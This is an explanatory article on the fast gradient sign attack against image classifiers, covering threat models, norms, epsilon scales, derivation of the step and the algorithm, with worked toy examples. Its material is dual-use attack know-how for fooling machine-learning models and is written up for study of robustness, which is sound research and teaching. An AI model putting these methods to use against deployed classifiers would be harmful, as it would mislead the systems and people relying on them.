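# The fast gradient sign attack and the epsilon-ball threat model for image classifiers

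## Image classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), using the model's gradients to choose the direction for each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, then at Google, introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The altered image is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err.

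FGSM is associated with a particular threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In this model, the attacker may submit any image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's, a set called the epsilon ball. For about a decade, most work on the robustness of image classifiers has measured robustness within such a ball, although many researchers doubt that real attackers stay inside one. Both the attack and the argument about it depend on how a classifier computes an answer from pixels.

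### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, for red, green and blue. Each number is normally a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), which fits into eight bits. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. One brightness level is then 1/255, or about 0.004, and eight levels are 8/255, or about 0.031. Papers use both scales for ε, so it helps to check which one a given value uses.

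A classifier turns this list into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss is 0 if that probability is 100%, about 0.69 if it is 50%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

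Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its scores. The training algorithm decides which way to adjust them by computing a gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An attacker can do the same calculation for the image, which produces a gradient with one entry per pixel value. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, compares training with an attack, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to make the loss large. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, can compute both gradients equally easily.

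Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and a classifier with two classes whose scores are

cat = 3x₁ + 0.5x₃

dog = 2x₂ + 1

For this image the scores are 2.05 and 1.6, which softmax turns into 61% for cat and 39% for dog. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.49, and its gradient with respect to the three pixels is (−1.17, +0.78, −0.19). The signs show that darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. The loss is about six times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the third, because the first gradient entry is about six times as large.

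An attacker now darkens the first pixel by 0.2, brightens the second by 0.1 and leaves the third alone. Based on the gradient, the loss should rise by 0.2 × 1.17 + 0.1 × 0.78, or about 0.31, to 0.80. The actual loss is 0.88. The probability of cat falls to 41%, and the classifier labels the image "dog". The estimate is slightly off because the gradient gives the exact slope of the loss only at the starting image. In a deep network, the estimate can become inaccurate much faster than in this toy example, which causes much of the later trouble with FGSM.

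### The size of a change

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. In the example δ = (−0.2, +0.1, 0). There are several ways to reduce such a list to a single size, or norm:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone uses the name.)
- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, here 0.3.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, here about 0.22.
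- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, here 0.2.

The choice of norm matters far more for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values than for three pixels. Shifting every value in the photograph by one brightness level gives an L∞ norm of 0.004, an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L1 norm of about 590. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives 1 under all three norms. The second change is therefore 255 times as large as the first under L∞, but smaller under L2. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ and declined to say which norm was best, since none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

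### Kinds of attack, and how to score them

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, which is harder, and how much harder depends on the choice. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported their targeted results for a random wrong class, for the easiest one and for the hardest one. (Older security papers sometimes use "targeted" for an attack on particular victims or samples, a clash that Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, take some trouble to sort out.)

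Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and justifies white-box analysis as a worst-case test.

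A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute model, attacking it, and submitting the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. This works to the extent that the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool a model they were not made for. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

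Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 40 after it, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The robust accuracy can only overstate the model's robustness, because a stronger attack might have caused it to misclassify some of those 40 images.

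Three datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Size in pixels | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs of many kinds of object | Varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 after that crop | 1,000 |

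MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small enough for quick experiments, and most defences are first tested on them. ImageNet is closer to the pictures that deployed systems handle, but experiments on it take far more computing time.

### Two routes to the same discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers began before the boom in neural networks. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer can start with the words that have the largest weights.

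Some security researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. The most aggressive evasion they could devise worked for 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli disagree, arguing that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one, so its failure didn't show that a better attack would fail.

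Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, presented a better attack the same year in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013; the online copy dates from 2017). They fixed a maximum distance from the original file and followed the gradient of the classifier's score until the file looked as legitimate as possible within that limit. Against PDF detectors they only added keywords, because deleting content can corrupt a file. Linear support vector machines almost always failed after five to ten additions. The attack worked nearly as well with a substitute model trained on only 100 files as it did with full knowledge of the target.

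Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files, which left the attack no gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could make progress again.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see which features a deep network had learned, not to study its security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and expected it to change the background or the shape of the object. On ImageNet, the search instead produced images that people could not tell from the originals.

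For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, they set out to

minimise ‖δ‖₂, provided that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The second condition just keeps the result a valid image. The first is awkward, because a label does not change gradually: it stays put and then jumps, so it gives an optimiser no slope to descend. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved a smoother problem, which Carlini and Wagner restate as

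minimise c·‖δ‖₂² + loss_t(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here loss_t is the loss the model would incur if t were the correct answer, so lowering it raises the probability of t. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distortion. If c is large, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same, but if c is small, the search reaches t and may change the image more than necessary. The procedure solves the problem for one value of c, adjusts c, solves it again, and keeps the smallest perturbation that produced the label t. The attack takes its name from its optimiser, L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose algorithm that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves.

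L-BFGS found adversarial examples reliably. The network labelled every altered image an ostrich in one set of pictures that Szegedy and colleagues say they picked at random. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%. The errors therefore had to depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

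More strangely, many of the altered images also misled networks with a different number of layers or different training settings, and even networks trained on a different set of images. This transfer suggested that the errors came from something the networks shared. If they had come only from quirks of each network's training data, networks trained on different data should have made different errors.

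### Explanations on offer in 2014

Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots" and suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of a network could magnify a small change. Goodfellow and colleagues write that people at the time speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little averaging over models and too little regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

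*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University that November, show how open the question was. The presenter found the magnification limits unpersuasive because they bound the worst case over all possible inputs and give little information about any particular photograph. One member of the audience wondered whether high dimension alone might be the cause, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most images may lie close to some boundary between classes. The presenter guessed that even ten million training images leave wide gaps around each one, and that training does not require a network to behave smoothly inside a gap. The presenter also suggested trying the experiment on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

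There was already reason to doubt that nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had also found them for shallow softmax regression, whose scores are linear in the pixels, and the spam filters of 2004 were linear too. One group of researchers considered nonlinearity a protection against adversarial examples in the same year that another considered it the cause.

Researchers needed many adversarial examples to test these ideas and to try the most obvious remedy, which was to train on them. Szegedy and colleagues had tried that with modest success. But the examples that fool a network change as its weights change, so training requires new ones throughout. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 60,000 constrained searches, each repeated for several values of c, and training takes many passes. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the lack of extensive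 experiments to the amount of computation required. Kurakin and colleagues also call the method "quite slow", and add that its perturbations are so slight that rounding the image back to 8-bit values sometimes undoes them. To train on adversarial examples at any scale, researchers needed an attack that took about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

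## The epsilon ball: what the attacker may and may not do

The L-BFGS attack searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most damaging change of that size. This requires a rule for which changes the attacker may make. They chose a limit on the L∞ norm, which became the most widely studied rule.

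### The permitted set

Take an image x with n values between 0 and 1, and a budget ε. The attacker may submit any image x + δ for which

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every value i.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image, as it did for L-BFGS. Together the two give every value its own interval, which runs from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and stops early at 0 or 1. The attacker can pick any point in each interval, whatever happens to the other values. For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the intervals run from 0.5 to 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.6. The permitted images fill a cube with sides of 0.2. (Mathematicians call any set of points within a given distance of a centre a ball, even if it has corners.)

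An 8-bit image file can hold only whole brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner ignore this limit while searching for a perturbation, then round the result. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They report that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1, about 25 levels, but does matter for their own, much smaller perturbations.

A classifier is robust at x if it gives the correct label y to every image in the ball. As with L-BFGS, the attacker usually works with the loss instead of the label:

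maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all permitted δ.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this maximisation inside a training objective, which is to choose the weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The same formula works with any set of permitted perturbations. Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Published figures for robust accuracy therefore usually come from attacks.

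The definition also assumes that y stays the correct label everywhere in the ball, so nobody has to look at the altered images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that drops this assumption. Attackers may submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, but it counts only if at least three people agree on what it shows.

### Goal, knowledge and starting image

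The epsilon ball specifies only which changes the attacker may make to the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers who propose a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment could clearly refute the defence's claims. In the usual version of the epsilon-ball threat model, the attacker seeks any wrong label, has white-box access to the model, and writes pixel values directly into its input, with no camera or printer in between.

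White-box access includes knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each image meets these conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

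The epsilon ball does not limit how much computation an attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) distinguishes attackers who alter an input after training from those who corrupt the training data. The epsilon ball covers only the first kind, so a model that resists them may still contain a backdoor planted through its training data.

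Papers often don't say explicitly how the attacker's starting image is chosen. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pieced together a common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker is given an image drawn at random from the data and must start from that image.

At a robust accuracy of 70%, for example, an attacker who receives a random image fails 70% of the time, but one who could choose the image would always succeed by picking from the other 30%. Some of that 30% may need no attack, since an image that the model already gets wrong counts as an error at ε = 0 (papers differ on whether to call such an image an adversarial example).

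The usual rules also let the attacker study the model after the defender has fixed it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the reverse order would greatly favour the defender, because an attack procedure that ignores the model produces a fixed distribution of images, and the defender could collect samples from it and train on them. A later section discusses whether any real attacker faces these conditions.

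A stated threat model also limits what an attacker can claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an adversarial perturbation with an L∞ norm below 0.1 refutes that claim only if its L2 norm is also below 1.5. Carlini and colleagues would still publish an example that exceeds the L2 limit, as a sign that the defence may be of limited use.

### The precision argument

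Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of norm on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image records nothing finer than one brightness level. They argue that it is not rational for a classifier to change its answer if every change to the input is smaller than the sensor or file format can register. A sensor rounds each value separately, so the limit applies to each change separately. This is the same as limiting the largest change, which is what the L∞ norm measures. Any number of values can change within this limit, whereas under an L2 limit each additional change uses up some of the budget.

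Read literally, the argument supports only an ε below 1/255. For an image already stored as an 8-bit file it supports even less, because rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Undefended networks fail close to this limit anyway. Carlini and Wagner made Google's Inception v3, which classifies 299 × 299 colour images, mislabel pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which changes a value by at most one level.

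The budgets that later became standard are well above the precision of the data. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and a common choice for MNIST is 0.3, or about 76 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used 0.25 on MNIST and justified it with a looser form of the precision argument. Each MNIST pixel in effect records ink or no ink, so they expected a classifier to cope with perturbations inside a range of width 0.5, and people can easily read such digits. This reasoning holds up fairly well for MNIST, because if every pixel really were 0 or 1, rounding would undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

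No similar argument works for photographs, because a camera can distinguish a pixel at level 100 from one at level 108, so ε needed a different justification. Mądry and colleagues say that the permitted set should capture perceptual similarity, and they leave better measures of it to future research. Croce and colleagues use thresholds from earlier papers, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. These are claims about human vision and image content, which sensor precision can't settle. Zhao treats the norm ball as an explicit, reproducible statement of the attacker's power, not as a full theory of what looks similar.

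### Reading a published epsilon

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper alone gives ε on three different scales. In its best-known figure, a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet mislabels after the attack, ε is 0.007. According to the caption, this is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers, so the attack changed the panda's pixels by about one brightness level. The value fits an input range about two units wide, such as −1 to 1, where one level is 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two levels.

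The CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper uses ε = 0.1 on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so 0.1 corresponds to about 0.05, or 13 levels. This conversion is rough because it treats the preprocessing as a simple rescaling. The ε = 0.25 for MNIST needs no conversion.

| ε as published | Data | Source | On the 0-to-1 scale | Brightness levels |
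|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | ImageNet | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Goodfellow and colleagues | roughly 0.05 | roughly 13 |
| 0.25 | MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 64 |
| 16 | ImageNet | Brown and colleagues | 0.063 | 16 |
| 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | Croce and colleagues | 0.031 | 8 |
| 4/255 | ImageNet | Croce and colleagues | 0.016 | 4 |

L0 sizes are not always comparable between papers. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change, while an earlier L0 attack counted each changed value separately. A perturbation that changes all three values of one pixel therefore has an L0 size of 1 by their count and 3 by the earlier one.

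### Hard cases

Some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values, show where the boundary of the ball runs.

| Change | Pixels changed | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Inside the ball at 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 8 levels | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 | Yes |
| Raise or lower each value by 8 levels at random | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 | Yes |
| Brighten one value by 9 levels | 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 | No |
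| Turn one white pixel black | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | No |
| Shift a pattern of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel | 1,024 | 55.4 | 1 | No |

The uniform brightening is inside the ball, provided that pixel values are capped at 255, and looks like a slightly longer exposure. The random version looks like grain and has the same size as the brightening in all three norms. A single black pixel added to a white background is outside the ball for every ε below 1, even though its L2 norm is almost the same as the brightening's.

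Translation is the most awkward case. After a shift of one pixel, each position holds its neighbour's old value, so the L∞ norm of the change is the largest difference between any two neighbours along the direction of the shift. The shifted image stays inside the ball at 8/255 only if those neighbours never differ by more than eight levels. A clear sky might meet this condition, but almost any picture with a sharp edge will not. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but, for most images, large in any of these norms. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the L2 and L∞ distances between an MNIST digit and shifted copies of it, and notes that L∞ distances can differ for shifts in opposite directions.

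A model can therefore be robust throughout the ball and still fail when somebody shifts the image slightly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) studies such failures with a different permitted set, in which the attacker chooses only an angle of rotation, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

### The shape and size of the ball

In high dimensions a cube reaches much further at its corners than at its faces. The centre of a face is at a distance ε from the original image. At a corner all n values have moved by ε, so by Pythagoras the L2 distance is

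√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√n.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is 1.74, about 55 times the distance to a face. For MNIST at 0.3 it is 8.4. The distance grows with resolution even when ε stays the same. At 4/255, it is 6.1 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 8.1 at Inception v3's 299 × 299 pixels. Points picked at random from the cube tend to lie about ε√(n/3) from the centre, or 1.0 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 cube has 2^3,072 corners, so an attacker has a great deal of room. When Mądry and colleagues ran a repeated gradient attack from many starting points within one ball, the high-loss images it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be.

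For comparison, Carlini and colleagues report that the median MNIST digit has a differently labelled digit less than 9 away in L2 distance. A corner of the MNIST ball is nearly as far from the original as that other digit is. The direction is different, though, because turning one digit into another usually means changing some pixels by almost the full range.

These lengths also show why robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 3,072 values, each can move by only 2.3 levels, while the L∞ rule permits 8. The same L2 budget lets the attacker move a single value by 127 levels, so neither ball contains the other.

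The ball contains a tiny fraction of all possible images. Brown and colleagues estimated this fraction for ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, using images of 229 × 229 pixels with one value per pixel and allowing the attacker 32 of the 256 possible levels at each pixel. The fraction within reach of a given image is then (32/256)^52,441, or about 10^−47,359. (Their paper prints 10^−4,494 for the neighbourhoods of 40,152 test images together, which looks like a slip, as their formula gives about 10^−47,354.) However, a range of ±16 levels contains 33 values, because the attacker may also leave a pixel unchanged, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Correcting for both gives a fraction of (33/256)^157,323, or about 10^−140,000.

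Brown and colleagues use the estimate to argue that the usual threat model covers very little of what an attacker could submit. They are right, but using this estimate exaggerates the point, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static that no test of a classifier would include. The ball also contains about 10^239,000 images, too many to check a classifier by trying them all.

### Other rules, and the search for the smallest change

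An L2 rule lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few values or spread it thinly over many. An L0 rule limits how many pixels may change but lets each take any value. A patch rule also requires the changed pixels to form one connected region, as a sticker would. Gilmer and colleagues note that the stickers researchers have used to fool road-sign classifiers count as small only under L0. Outside images, the choice of rule may depend on the data. Carlini and colleagues would look more closely at L0 when the features are binary, since a binary feature can only flip or stay the same.

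Attacks also differ in how they use the norm. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of over 100 attack implementations, sorts them into two families. A fixed-budget attack such as FGSM takes ε as given and tries to raise the loss as much as possible. Researchers score it by the share of images it fools, so it gains nothing by using less than the full budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and researchers usually score it by the mean or median size of those perturbations. A median of 0.02 means the attack could fool the model on half the images with a budget of 0.02.

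For a linear classifier with two classes, Zhao gives an exact formula for the smallest perturbation under any of these norms except L0. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat score minus the dog score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1, which is 0.45 for the original image. Under L∞, the distance to the boundary is this difference divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.45 / 5.5, or about 0.082. A fixed-budget attack therefore cannot succeed at ε = 0.05 but can at ε = 0.1.

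Deep networks have no such formula. DeepFool, an L2 attack, treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the nearest boundary, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner keep the two-term objective of L-BFGS, but they tested seven versions of the term that encourages the target label. The best version uses the difference between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The worst, cross-entropy, needed perturbations about three times as large. Both attacks may miss a smaller perturbation, so the distances they find are upper limits.

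An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image gives more information than one that tests a single budget. Sorting the distances it finds gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each ε or a search over budgets for each image. To compare the two kinds of attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε for every attack and compare each curve with the one given by the smallest distances that any attack found.

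The norm also determines which pixels the smallest successful attack changes. In the cat-and-dog example, the smallest attack under L1 darkens only the first pixel, by 0.15, because that pixel has the largest weight. Under L∞, the smallest attack changes all three pixels by 0.082, including the third, which hardly affects the scores. L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing another pixel by the same amount doesn't make the attack larger.

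## The gradient-sign step: derivation, algorithm and first results

A linear classifier has a fixed weight for each pixel, so an attacker can calculate the most damaging perturbation directly. A deep network has no such weights, but the attacker can use the gradient of the loss at the current image instead. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that this gradient is constant throughout the epsilon ball. This assumption replaces a maximisation that nobody can solve exactly for a large network with one that has a closed-form solution.

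### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g·δ,

where the dot product g·δ is g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. This is the first-order approximation of the loss. The attacker can't change loss(x, y), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible.

Under the L∞ rule, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are. Each term of the sum contains only one δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time:

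- If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, which adds εgᵢ.
- If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε, which adds ε|gᵢ|.
- If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and δᵢ = 0 will do.

All three cases fit into one formula:

δ = ε sign(g), with an estimated gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

No permitted perturbation gives the approximation a larger value, since no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) derives the same step from Hölder's inequality, which limits a dot product to ‖g‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of δ.

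The best step is different under L2 because the pixels share one budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ε‖g‖₂, and it reaches this limit only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. Under L1, the attacker should use the whole budget on the value whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists all three solutions. For the cat picture, whose gradient was (−1.17, +0.78, −0.19), a budget of 0.1 gives the following steps.

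| Norm | Best step | δ for the cat picture | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε sign(g) | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.21 |
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | (−0.082, +0.055, −0.014) | 0.14 |
| L1 | ε on the largest entry only | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.12 |

The estimated gain decreases down the table because, for the same ε, the L2 ball fits inside the L∞ cube and the L1 ball fits inside the L2 ball. The actual increase in loss from the L∞ step is 0.25, and the classifier then labels the picture "dog".

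In Korotkova and Katrutsa's experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM changed an average of 3,071.9 of the 3,072 values in an image, while a single L1 step changed one.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, its correct label y, the budget ε and white-box access to the network.

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for label y. This is the forward pass.
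2. Keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. This is the backward pass.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign, which is +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Clipping leaves each value at the end of its permitted interval, which is still the best choice for that value under the approximation, though the gain from a clipped value is smaller than ε|gᵢ|. If the original is an 8-bit image and ε is a whole number of brightness levels, the altered image is also a valid 8-bit image, so the attacker avoids the rounding that sometimes undid L-BFGS perturbations.

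Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library, implements steps 3 to 5 in three lines of code. The tutorial's network takes MNIST pixel values that have been normalized by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.3081. Adding 0.1 on that scale would change the real pixel values by only 0.03, so the program converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the perturbation and normalizes the result. It doesn't have to convert the gradient, because dividing by a positive number leaves the signs unchanged.

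The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, like an ordinary training step. This speed removed the main obstacle to training on adversarial examples, which was that L-BFGS took too long. Inkawhich's program tests seven values of ε, including zero, on the 10,000 MNIST test images, one image at a time, and the whole tutorial runs in about two and a half minutes on a graphics processor. Carlini and Wagner stress that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method for speed rather than to find the closest adversarial example. The algorithm doesn't check whether the label has changed, so checking takes another forward pass.

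For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label t and subtracts the step, which makes t more probable:

x′ = x − ε sign(gradient of loss_t at x), followed by the same clipping.

With two classes, this gives the same perturbation as the untargeted attack, but the choice of target matters more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that an untargeted attack may merely change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They preferred to target the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which might change the prediction from a dog to an aeroplane. An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can run the untargeted attack with the network's prediction in its place.

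### A worked example

This example uses a two-class linear model with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. Every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. The model gives one image a score of 3.0 in favour of the correct class, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts into a probability of 95%. The budget is ε = 0.1, and no pixel is within 0.1 of black or white, so clipping has no effect.

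The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is too little to matter on its own. Together they lower it by

784 × 0.005 = 3.92.

The score falls from 3.0 to −0.92 and the probability of the correct class from 95% to 28%, so the model gives the wrong label. A budget of 0.077 would have been just enough to bring the score to zero.

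Now suppose that someone flips a coin for each pixel and brightens or darkens it by 0.1 accordingly. The noise has the same L∞ and L2 norms as the attack. Each pixel still moves the score by 0.005, but about half the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

0.005 × √784 = 0.14.

A typical draw leaves the probability between about 94.6% and 95.9%. To change the label, the noise would have to lower the score by more than 21 standard deviations. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise often reduces the loss.

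The attack shifts the score by 28 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by the noise, and 28 is the square root of the number of inputs, 784. For a model with weights of equal magnitude and the 150,528 inputs of a cropped ImageNet photograph, the ratio would be 388.

The attack is somewhat weaker on a real MNIST digit than in this example because most of the image is pure black. Clipping cancels any change that would darken a black pixel, so the attacker would lose roughly half of the changes to the background.

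### Where the step is exact

In this example, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.19, but the loss rises by 1.21. The sign step is still the most damaging perturbation in the ball. The loss of a two-class linear model depends only on the score for the correct class and rises as that score falls, so the lowest score gives the highest loss. Because the score is linear in the pixels, the sign step reaches its exact minimum over the ball.

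This applies to logistic regression, the standard two-class linear classifier. The signs of its gradient depend only on the weights and the correct label, so the attack makes the same change to every image of a class, apart from clipping. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, they added one pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. They remark that people can't readily see what the pattern has to do with 3s or 7s.

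For a linear classifier with ten classes, the gradient signs at the starting image may not give the highest loss. Each wrong class has its own weights, and the gradient combines them in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, which change as the image changes. By computing the best step towards each of the nine wrong classes separately, the attacker can still determine exactly whether the model will fail. Cross-entropy is convex in the image when the scores are linear, so the loss rises by at least the first-order estimate.

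Deep networks offer neither of these guarantees. Mądry and colleagues explain in their lecture notes that many are piecewise linear, so the scores follow one linear formula in one small region of the input space and another in the next. The gradient describes the region that contains the original image, but a step of size ε may cross many others. According to the notes, the attack works only to the extent that local information predicts the model's behaviour in the surrounding neighbourhood.

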